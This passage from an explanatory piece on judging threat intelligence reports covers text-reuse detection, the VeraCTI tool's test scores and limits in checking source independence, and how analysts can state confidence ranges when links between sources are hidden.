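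*Text-reuse detection* works on ordinary prose. A common version splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and counts the runs that two documents share. The first two paragraphs of Sivesind's article contain 89 such runs, and 65 of them also appear in Red Sky Alliance's article. One stretch of 57 words is identical. Separate writers summarising the same paper would normally share little beyond names and titles. The method doesn't show who copied whom, and it misses thorough paraphrases, which a language model can now produce in seconds.

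Researchers have also tried using language models to check threat reports. *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Janku, Xiao and Caris, 2025) presents VeraCTI, a program that extracts a report's main points and indicators, searches the web and several security databases for them, and has a model estimate how likely the report is to be misleading. The researchers tested it on 50 genuine reports, 50 invented by language models, and 50 genuine reports they had altered by hand. The table gives the F1 score for each type, which combines the share of reports of that type the program caught with how often it was right when it named that type. A perfect score is 1.

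| Type of report | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.90 |
| Invented | 0.95 |
| Altered | 0.79 |
| Overall | 0.88 |

These are good results for spotting fabricated claims, but VeraCTI doesn't test whether its sources are independent. It measures corroboration by how many web pages match a claim and how closely they match. The sample output describes a report about a software flaw as supported by "multiple independent and reputable sources", but two of the six pages listed come from the same news site, and two others mainly concern a different flaw.

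The program also wrongly flagged some genuine reports of new threats because few other pages mentioned them yet. A provider's first account of an attack would have the same problem, while the 80% claim might have done well because it has many copies. The test had no category for honest reports with bad statistics, so its scores don't show how the program would handle one.

A tool of this kind could be more useful if it built the source tree before counting pages. It could extract each page's citations, compare dates and wording, and group the pages by origin. An analyst would still need to check the links, since a model can report false connections and miss real ones.

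### What to do when confidentiality hides the link

Sometimes an analyst knows that two organisations were in contact but can't learn what they told each other. He should then calculate his confidence twice, once assuming the second report depends entirely on the first and once assuming it is independent, and state the range. In the earlier example of the shipping company, the two figures are 60% and 90%. He should report "between 60% and 90%, depending on whether the second company had its own evidence", because giving either number alone would overstate what he knows.

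Each component claim needs its own probability range. In the hotel Wi-Fi case, the range is narrow for the claim that networks were hijacked but much wider for Microsoft's broad statement about AI, which may have come from Anthropic. The range may not matter for every decision. A company that would warn its travelling staff at a probability of 60% can do so without finding out who briefed whom.

A publisher could narrow the range by answering a few questions that don't identify any victim:

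- Which component claims rest on your own records, and what kind of records are they?
- Did you reach your conclusion about the attackers before or after you heard another organisation's?
- Did another organisation give you leads, and how many did you check and reject?
- Did anyone outside your company examine the raw evidence, or only your summary of it?
- How many victims did you contact, and how many confirmed an intrusion?
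- For a statistic, what did you count as AI use, and what was the total?

Some answers could help an attacker. If a provider says when it first noticed him, he learns how long it was watching and perhaps which mistake gave him away. The provider could leave out the date and state only which organisation recognised the activity first.
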